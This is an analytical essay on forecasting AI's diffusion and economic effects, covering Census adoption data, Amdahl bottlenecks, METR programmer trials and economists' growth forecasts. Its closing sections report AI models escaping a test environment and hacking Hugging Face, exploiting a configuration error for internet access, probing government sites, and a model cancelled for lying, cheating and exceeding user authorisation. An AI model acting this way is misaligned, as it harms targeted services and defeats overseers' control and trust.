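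Willison returned to the data because of a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo, in which AI use at large firms seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. On the broader question, use at those firms then rose from about 30% to 40.7% in eight months. The two series aren't comparable, but the rise makes it unlikely that adoption had already levelled off, which a reader could easily have concluded from the chart.

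In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Kent Applied lists the first two results as 24.2% and 25.0%, one below and one above the last figure for the old wording. The new name seems to have made little difference. However, the survey is too noisy to rule out a small effect, since the share once fell by 1.4 points in two weeks in early 2026.

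The definition of use affects the figure even more than these changes in wording. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a similar gap in earlier figures, between about 9% in the Census survey and 72% in a report by the consultancy McKinsey. On some definitions, then, the milestone "half of firms use AI" has already been reached.

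### How well firms predicted their own use

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares these answers with actual adoption. At first, adoption was slower than firms expected. It was then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations.

TechInformed reports that firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI by the summer, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use in June was in line with this. At the end of 2025, according to TechInformed, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

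Firms' most recent expectations of their own AI use were slightly too low. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of firms surveyed from December to early May expected to use AI within six months. Under the newest wording of the survey question, use passed 23% in August and was 25% by the start of November.

Firms' predictions of AI use were within two percentage points of actual use on average, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly by industry. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill. With the survey's old question, national use rose by only about 1.6 points every six months, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would also have been within two points on average.

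Goldschlag offers better evidence that firms can anticipate some of their own AI use. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use sped up. A no-change forecast, or an S-curve fitted to past use, would have missed the speed-up. But six months is a short horizon, and we can't tell from firms' plans how far AI use will eventually spread.

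### The case for slow diffusion

People who expect slow diffusion, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, point to safety, regulation and the need for firms to reorganise. Supporting the last point, a 2024 study by Bonney and colleagues found that many firms that adopted AI had to train staff, develop new ways of working and buy cloud services. Buying a chatbot subscription takes minutes, but these changes take management time and may have to wait for other projects.

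AI use is also still light. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 24% of people who use AI at work had used it every day in the previous week, and 30% had not used it at all.

The most common reason firms gave in 2024 for not adopting AI was that it didn't apply to their business. This is weak evidence about the share of firms that will eventually adopt AI, rather than about how fast they will do so. A roofing company that had no use for AI in 2024 may have one when AI systems can handle its quotes and invoices. The ceiling on adoption can therefore rise as the technology improves, which is another reason to distrust estimates of it fitted to early data.

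Regulation doesn't seem to have stopped firms from trying AI. Health care is heavily regulated and mistakes there can be fatal, yet 27.6% of firms in health care and social assistance were using AI in early October, according to Kent Applied's table, three percentage points above the figure for all US firms. However, the Census survey counts a clinic that uses AI to write letters the same as one that uses it for diagnosis, so safety rules could hold back AI diagnosis for years without affecting the figure.

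### The case for fast diffusion

Factory owners had to buy electric motors, whereas most people can use AI on a phone or computer they already own. This explanation fits Goldschlag's examples, in which social media spread far faster than robots, and ChatGPT's growth to 1.2 billion weekly users in under four years. The argument is strong for software that people can start using by themselves, but it gives much less reason to think that a firm can quickly connect AI to its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

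Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper AI should speed up adoption and increase the share of people and firms that eventually adopt it. The effect will be smaller where the main cost is staff time spent reorganising work, and firms that want the newest models don't get the full price reduction.

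The most distinctive argument for faster adoption is that AI can help install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's other systems and explain to staff how to use it. If this effect is large, adoption should be faster than an ordinary S-curve predicts as AI systems improve.

The Census figures provide a rough test of whether AI speeds its own adoption by helping with installation. AI use rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April 2026 and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. Some acceleration is normal, because a logistic curve gets steeper until it reaches half its ceiling. But a curve based on the first 22 weeks, with a ceiling of 100%, would have reached only 22.8% in early October, 1.8 points below the actual figure. A lower ceiling would widen the gap. The speed-up is somewhat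 larger than the survey's usual jumps, but better models or lower prices could have caused it just as easily.

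## Why effects on work and output arrive out of step with use

A firm can use AI every day and produce little more than before, because AI speeds up some steps of a job but not others. An AI system may write software in minutes, but the customer still waits two days for an engineer to check it. The check is a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

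### Amdahl's formula

Engineers calculate the effect of a bottleneck with a formula that bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer. He argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only part of its work. Let f be the fraction of a job's original time that AI affects, and s the number of times faster that part becomes. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − f) + f/s days, so:

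speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 80% of a one-day job ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the other 20% would still take 0.2 days, so the job can never get more than five times faster.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share runs 10 times faster | Whole job, if it runs 100 times faster | Limit |
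|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

If AI speeds up 80% of a job, raising that speedup from 10 times to 100 times makes the whole job only about a third faster. A forecaster who expects output to rise in proportion to AI's speed at the tasks it can already do will therefore forecast too large an increase.

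Later on, forecasters may expect too little. If AI does its part of a job 100 times faster, expanding that part from 80% to 95% of the job makes the whole job 3.5 times faster than it was at 80%, and going from 95% to 99% triples that speed. Effects can stay modest for years and then grow quickly as AI takes over the remaining steps.

### Slow sectors and unmeasured investment

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies in weak-link models of growth. In these models, cheap software can't make up for a shortage of nurses, so the sectors that improve slowly limit total growth. Suppose an economy starts out spending half its money on software and half on care, and people always buy the same amount of software for each unit of care. Productivity grows by 20% a year in software and 1% in care. Output per hour of work rises by almost 10% in the first year. After 20 years, software has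 become so cheap that it accounts for only 3% of spending, and growth has fallen to 1.5% a year, even though software productivity is still growing by 20% a year.

Economists call this shift of spending towards slow sectors Baumol's cost disease. The example exaggerates it, because people buy more of things that become cheaper. The less they do so, the more closely the economy follows Amdahl's formula.

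The productivity J-curve describes a different delay, caused by the way statisticians measure output. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 1,000 machines a year. Their managers introduce AI and take ten people off production for a year to reorganise the firm's records and train everyone else. Output falls to 900 machines and measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics include those ten people's hours but not the value of the reorganised records and training. When the ten return to production, the firm makes 1,200 machines a year with the same staff. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises well above its starting point, which gives the curve its J shape.

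Some economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect spending to move from labour towards computing power and data centres. They expect this shift to raise GDP only once productivity improves.

During the dip in a J-curve, a technology that will later raise output looks exactly like one that doesn't work. Supporters of the J-curve can therefore explain away any number of disappointing years, so the idea is useful for forecasting only if they say in advance how long the dip should last.

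### Could AI remove the bottlenecks too?

People who expect fast change reply that f is not fixed. If engineers are slow to check code, companies will build AI systems to check it. A system that outperformed people at every step would leave no slow human step, so Amdahl's limit would no longer apply. AI systems might also find ways around a slow step. A researcher who chooses experiments better needs fewer of them, and so can make faster progress even if each experiment takes as long as before.

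Sceptics answer that complicated work has many small steps, and that a few AI can't speed up are enough to limit the pace of the whole. If a research project involves 200 activities, and the ten that AI can't speed up account for only 1% of the work, the project can run at most 100 times faster. Most people would call a speedup of that size a transformation, so this version of the argument counts against only the most extreme forecasts.

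The reply is strongest for steps that consist of thinking, writing or using a computer, and much weaker for court cases, safety trials and other delays of fixed length. It also can't be used to predict when a large effect will arrive. The effect stays small until AI can do the last important step, and the 2016 survey of AI researchers showed how badly experts can misjudge which ability will come last.

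### METR's trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known randomised trial that began with confident forecasts. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large, mature open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

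The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When it was allowed, programmers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Because the programmers described the tasks before they were assigned, the results could not look better just because programmers split their work into smaller pieces when using AI.

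Programmers in one study expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Economists consulted for the study predicted 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

In earlier trials, programmers finished set exercises 21% to 56% faster with AI. But one exercise was to write a very simple web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the language models' training data. The METR programmers worked on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or would stay unhelpful in this one.

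METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results alongside the original one:

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

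The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up suggests that AI tools became much more useful within a year, although both later intervals include no effect. METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take AI two hours but would take him 20. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

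Results from the tasks that did enter the trial fit this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If people held back the tasks that AI would have sped up most, the average speed-up on the remaining tasks understates the average across all tasks.

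Programmers' own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher may build an interactive chart of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the project gains little if the chart isn't very important to it.

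Even the value estimates may be too high. The first trial had shown that programmers could misjudge AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew this, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

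### From written code to released software

Programmers can write more code without their users getting more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who had started using AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared how their work changed. They measured coding activity mainly by the number of commits, or sets of changes saved to a project.

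Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding activity led to 50% more projects and only 30% more releases, the finished versions that programmers publish for users. In the same study, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

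They explain this as a weak-link effect. To measure it, they estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, or how easily one can replace the other. At zero, a firm needs the two in fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier replacement. Their estimate of 0.25 means that AI can't easily replace the human part of the work. In a simple model with that elasticity and equal weights on the two, ten times as much AI effort raises output by only 26% if human effort stays the same.

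Amdahl's formula implies that if coding became 2.8 times faster (a 180% increase) and releases rose by 30%, coding was originally about 36% of the work behind a release. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56% from their original level.

That calculation assumes that commits measure useful work. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can produce longer code that does the same thing, or encourage programmers to divide their work into smaller changes. If this happened on GitHub, coding improved by less than 180%, and less of the gain was lost before release. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, so matching may not have removed every difference between them. The lack of growth in app use is harder to explain as a measurement problem, but new apps may need more time to attract users.

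### The jobs of young workers

Evidence about employment is more contested. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that reach different conclusions. The most widely discussed is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which found a 13% relative fall in US employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI after generative AI became widespread. Effects on older workers and less exposed fields were limited.

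Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link between the fall and individual firms' use of generative AI. If firms had replaced young staff with AI, the falls would probably be largest at the firms that used it.

The Danish result seriously weakens the case that AI caused the fall, but doesn't rule it out. Managers might stop hiring because they expect to use AI later, or firms that use AI might take business from those that don't, so jobs disappear at firms without AI. Alternatively, something else may have reduced demand for the same kinds of workers at the same time. Karger and colleagues also cite evidence that employment in highly exposed US sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen and the overall mix of occupations had changed little.

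A forecast of the order of changes depends on which explanation is right. If something other than AI caused the fall, AI's effect on young workers' jobs may not have happened yet.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that within five years AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, though he allowed it might take ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that radiologists are now in greater demand, and that the American College of Radiology has called the shortage of them a crisis. Some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

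AI did spread through the field. The college lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, including tools that mark possible tumours and help draft reports. Hinton was much closer to right about AI's capability and use than about jobs, where he got the direction wrong. Chicago Booth Review concludes that he was not wrong about the technology, which is a little generous, because hundreds of products for separate tasks don't show that AI reads scans better than radiologists overall.

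The general reason, according to Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), is that one person has to do most of a job's tasks together. Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against a patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them and take responsibility for the report. Demand for scans also grew, partly because the population aged. Knowing that a machine will soon do a task is therefore not enough to predict whether employers will want more or fewer people. AI may still have affected the demand for radiologists, since the shortage might be worse without it.

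### One formula and a tenfold difference in growth

Economists who forecast AI's effect on the whole economy have to put numbers on the tasks AI will affect, how widely firms will use it and how much they will save. Two well-known papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used the same formula to forecast total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for, so it rises when an economy produces more from the same resources. The formula is:

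TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × average cost saving × labour share

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows how Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He assumed that tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of them, which comes to 4.6% of GDP. Multiplying this by his average cost saving of 27% on those tasks gives 1.2%, and multiplying again by labour's 53.5% share of the value of exposed work gives 0.66%.

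Aghion and Bunel made every input larger and got a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with theirs one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | | | | 0.66% |
| Share of GDP from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
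| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so several moderate disagreements produce a very large gap, even though no single input makes a tenfold difference. On a logarithmic scale, the exposed share accounts for about 47% of the gap, the share worth automating for 33% and the cost saving for 17%. The exposed share depends partly on a judgement about what AI can do, while the share worth automating depends mostly on diffusion. Two economists could therefore agree about AI's abilities and still make quite different growth forecasts.

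In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues used a similar method, with slightly different definitions, for three scenarios up to 2030. The MIT Stone Center converts their results to gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. The largest scenario assumes that AI affects half of all tasks, that people use it in 60% of the cases where it applies, and that costs in those cases fall by more than half.

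METR's trials give reason to doubt the cost-saving input. Experts expected AI to save experienced programmers nearly 40% of their time, about the same as Aghion and Bunel's figure for the average cost saving, but at the time AI slowed them down. The formula also leaves out any speed-up in research. Aghion and Bunel thought the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of new ideas, which is the feedback loop behind forecasts of explosive growth.

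### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Most growth forecasts combine a guess about AI's abilities with a guess about the effects of those abilities. Karger and colleagues separated the two by asking people what they expected overall and what they would expect if AI reached particular levels of ability by 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average.

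The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey. To compensate, the researchers gave more weight to economists whose experience and location were under-represented.

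The three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it:

- **Slow:** AI systems are capable assistants. They can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI systems can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
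- **Rapid:** AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. They reduce years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, with 45% on slow and 13% on rapid. Every group thought moderate or rapid progress, taken together, more likely than slow progress. Yet economists' overall forecasts, which Karger and colleagues call unconditional, stay close to past trends:

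| Economists' median forecast | Recent figure | 2030 overall | 2030 if rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
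| Work hours that use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Economists expect the share of working hours in which people use generative AI to roughly triple by 2030, with almost no change in GDP growth. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect growth of 3.5% in 2050, below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. In the same scenario, superforecasters expect 4.0%, the public 4.5% and AI experts 5.3%. Every group's median is far below the 30% a year that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

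The fall in the share of adults working or looking for work has causes besides AI, such as an ageing population. Economists expect the share to be 59.2% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues estimate from that difference that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs.

Economists who expected little change most often said that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars, ageing, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. People whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles. The survey displayed past growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn people's forecasts towards those figures.

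The uncertainty around the medians is also large. Economists gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for annual GDP growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress. The bottom of that range is below today's growth rate.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and less about how AI will spread or how easily it can replace human services. The forecasts include a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth and an estimate of 2.8 points by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

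Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of forecasts according to its sources. It starts from a standard rule:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

If forecasters were unsure only about AI's progress, nearly all the variance would lie between scenarios, because anyone who knew the scenario would also know the growth rate. Karger and colleagues then divided each part again, into the doubt that individual forecasters expressed and the disagreement among them. The table gives the results for economists, as shares of the total variance:

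| Forecast | Own doubt about effects | Disagreement about effects | Own doubt about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Adults in work or looking for it, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Adults in work or looking for it, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

In economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about effects accounts for about 50 times as much variance as disagreement about pace. Another expert panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than the economists did but made similar economic forecasts, which also suggests that beliefs about pace influence these forecasts only slightly.

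The 50-fold ratio is probably too high, though, because Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios to make the calculation possible. Any disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about effects. Economists disagreed most about the likelihood of the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for 2030 were similar, at 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so on a rough estimate this disagreement can account for only about 2% of the total variance. Disagreement about effects would still be several times larger than disagreement about the pace of progress.

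Karger and colleagues mention the related problem that two people may imagine different abilities when they read the same scenario. The results for 2050 are also harder to interpret, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect very different progress over the following 20 years, and the calculation also counts that difference as disagreement about effects.

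Cunningham may still be right about the wider public debate. Some people in the AI industry expect far more capable systems than the rapid scenario describes, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not represent these people. Disagreement about how capable AI will become probably explains more of the difference between their forecasts and a typical economist's than it does of the differences among economists. But it can't explain the whole difference, because AI experts expected faster growth than economists did even when both groups considered the same scenario.

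Each economist's own uncertainty about AI's effects accounts for the largest part of the variance in economists' combined forecast for GDP growth in 2030. The forecast's standard deviation is 1.49 percentage points, and would fall only to 1.36 if the economists learned that AI progress would be slow or moderate. Learning that progress would be rapid would make them less certain about growth, raising the standard deviation to 1.98.

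## How decisions and forecasts themselves change the course of events

A forecast about AI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can affect its own outcome, because the people who train, fund and regulate AI systems may read it and act differently. The order of events also depends on choices that trends in AI test scores don't cover, such as whether a company releases a finished model.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

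In his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton coined that term for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he illustrated it with an invented run on a bank. Customers of a sound bank hear that it will fail, they all withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. Nobody could have predicted this from the bank's accounts alone. Karl Popper later called the same idea the "Oedipus effect".

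A self-defeating forecast makes its own outcome less likely. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that AI agents will cause a major power cut next year if she keeps quiet. If she publishes a probability *p*, governments take precautions in proportion to it, and the actual chance becomes:

actual chance = 0.80 − 0.6*p*

If she publishes 80%, the actual chance falls to 32%. Her expected Brier score is then about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%, even though her warning was useful. Only a published forecast of 50% would match the resulting chance. To find that figure, she has to know how governments will respond, which may be harder to predict than the power cut.

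A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing a conditional forecast, such as an 80% chance of an event if governments take no new precautions. But then she hasn't estimated whether governments will take precautions.

### How a forecast reaches the people who decide

Investors who read that AI systems will soon automate programming may put more money into AI companies. The companies can then buy more chips and train larger models, so automated programming arrives sooner. Forecasters sometimes act on their own forecasts, as Erdil and Barnett did when they co-founded Mechanize to automate ordinary work.

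An AI company may hurry if it expects a rival to get ahead, or slow down if it expects its next model to be dangerous. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, partly because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the extra monitoring that followed. If the precautions prevent an attack, outsiders may conclude that there was never any danger.

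*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that AI companies publish data on how far they have automated their research, so that outside experts can project trends and policymakers can respond. Forecasters already have some access to government. According to the website of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, but this does not show that his forecasts changed any law.

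A single forecast can speed up one milestone and delay another. If a prediction of rapid automation attracts investment and also persuades legislators to restrict AI in hospitals, automated programming will come sooner and automated diagnosis later. If the forecaster expected the two close together, they could then happen in the opposite order from the one predicted.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued during the pause. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August.

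OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, a forecaster relying on public information would have thought the pause was still in force.

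The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all of OpenAI's work, they would have delayed every later milestone by less than a month and left the order unchanged. But OpenAI moved safety research to its new, more secure systems first, while many Astra training and testing jobs waited. As a result, safety research results could come earlier relative to new abilities.

Monitoring could cause a longer delay than the pauses because it uses extra computing power for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If all of OpenAI's progress slowed in proportion, a milestone two years away would arrive almost five months late, and one four years away almost ten months late. The real delay should be much smaller, because the monitoring doesn't cover all of OpenAI's work and the company can buy more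 chips.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had held the model back. It told reporters that the model was better than earlier ones in some respects but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the launch of the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

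The cancellation delayed customers' access to a new Astra by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the first one. Because the model already existed, the decision could postpone milestones in use and their economic effects without delaying milestones in capability.

### Calls for a slower pace

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. These calls do not delay anything until companies or governments act on them. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single company should decide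 the pace of AI.

If governments did act, the design of the rule would determine which milestones moved. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares several designs. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. Most of the resulting delay would come while AI was at relatively low levels of ability. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, which would allow faster progress than the first rule at lower levels of ability and slower progress at higher ones.

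AI companies can currently use a new model in their own research before they release it. The nine-month rule could also reverse that order, since the public would probably get each model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

President Trump rejected a slowdown in late September, telling reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". His refusal makes a federal slowdown, which would have delayed every US company at once, less likely, but it doesn't bring any milestone forward. However, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, claims that his administration regularly prevents the release of advanced models. If so, federal policy is already delaying their use.

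### Data centres in Texas

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of data centres seeking connection to the state's power grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped approving new connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more and suspended a study of future ones. On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the state was issuing permits again by 16 November, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

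The grid pause could delay milestones that require much more computing power than AI companies have now, but the delay may be very small if companies can build in other states. The pause has little effect on models that companies have already trained or on firms learning to use them.

The size of the queue exaggerates how much demand is at stake. In August, projects in it were asking for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times Texas's record demand. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it put projects totalling only 66 gigawatts in its top category and excluded 302 gigawatts from the study. The head of the utility commission had said in June that much of the demand would never come to Texas. Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, also reports that some policy watchers doubt the audits would do much to slow growth.

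### What the AI Futures Project leaves out

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August 2026, estimates when AI companies will have an "automated coder". This is an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All the dates assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible.

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who wrote the update, admit that they had been unclear about political and other non-technical delays. Their earlier documents implied that they had allowed for such delays, but they hadn't thought much about them, and some of the three had assumed there would be none. They now think a forecast without a slowdown is more informative than trying to guess how likely various slowdowns are.

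The condition is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it needs to know what would happen if it did not. But it leaves out the chance of a slowdown and how long one would last, so readers can't treat the dates as forecasts of when things will happen. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut that figure to 30%. Her overall forecast is:

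0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

The condition also makes the forecast hard to check. OpenAI had already interrupted some of its work when the update appeared, so progress was slightly slower than it could have been. If an automated coder arrives in March 2030, Halstead's forecast could have been wrong, or the pauses could have caused the delay.

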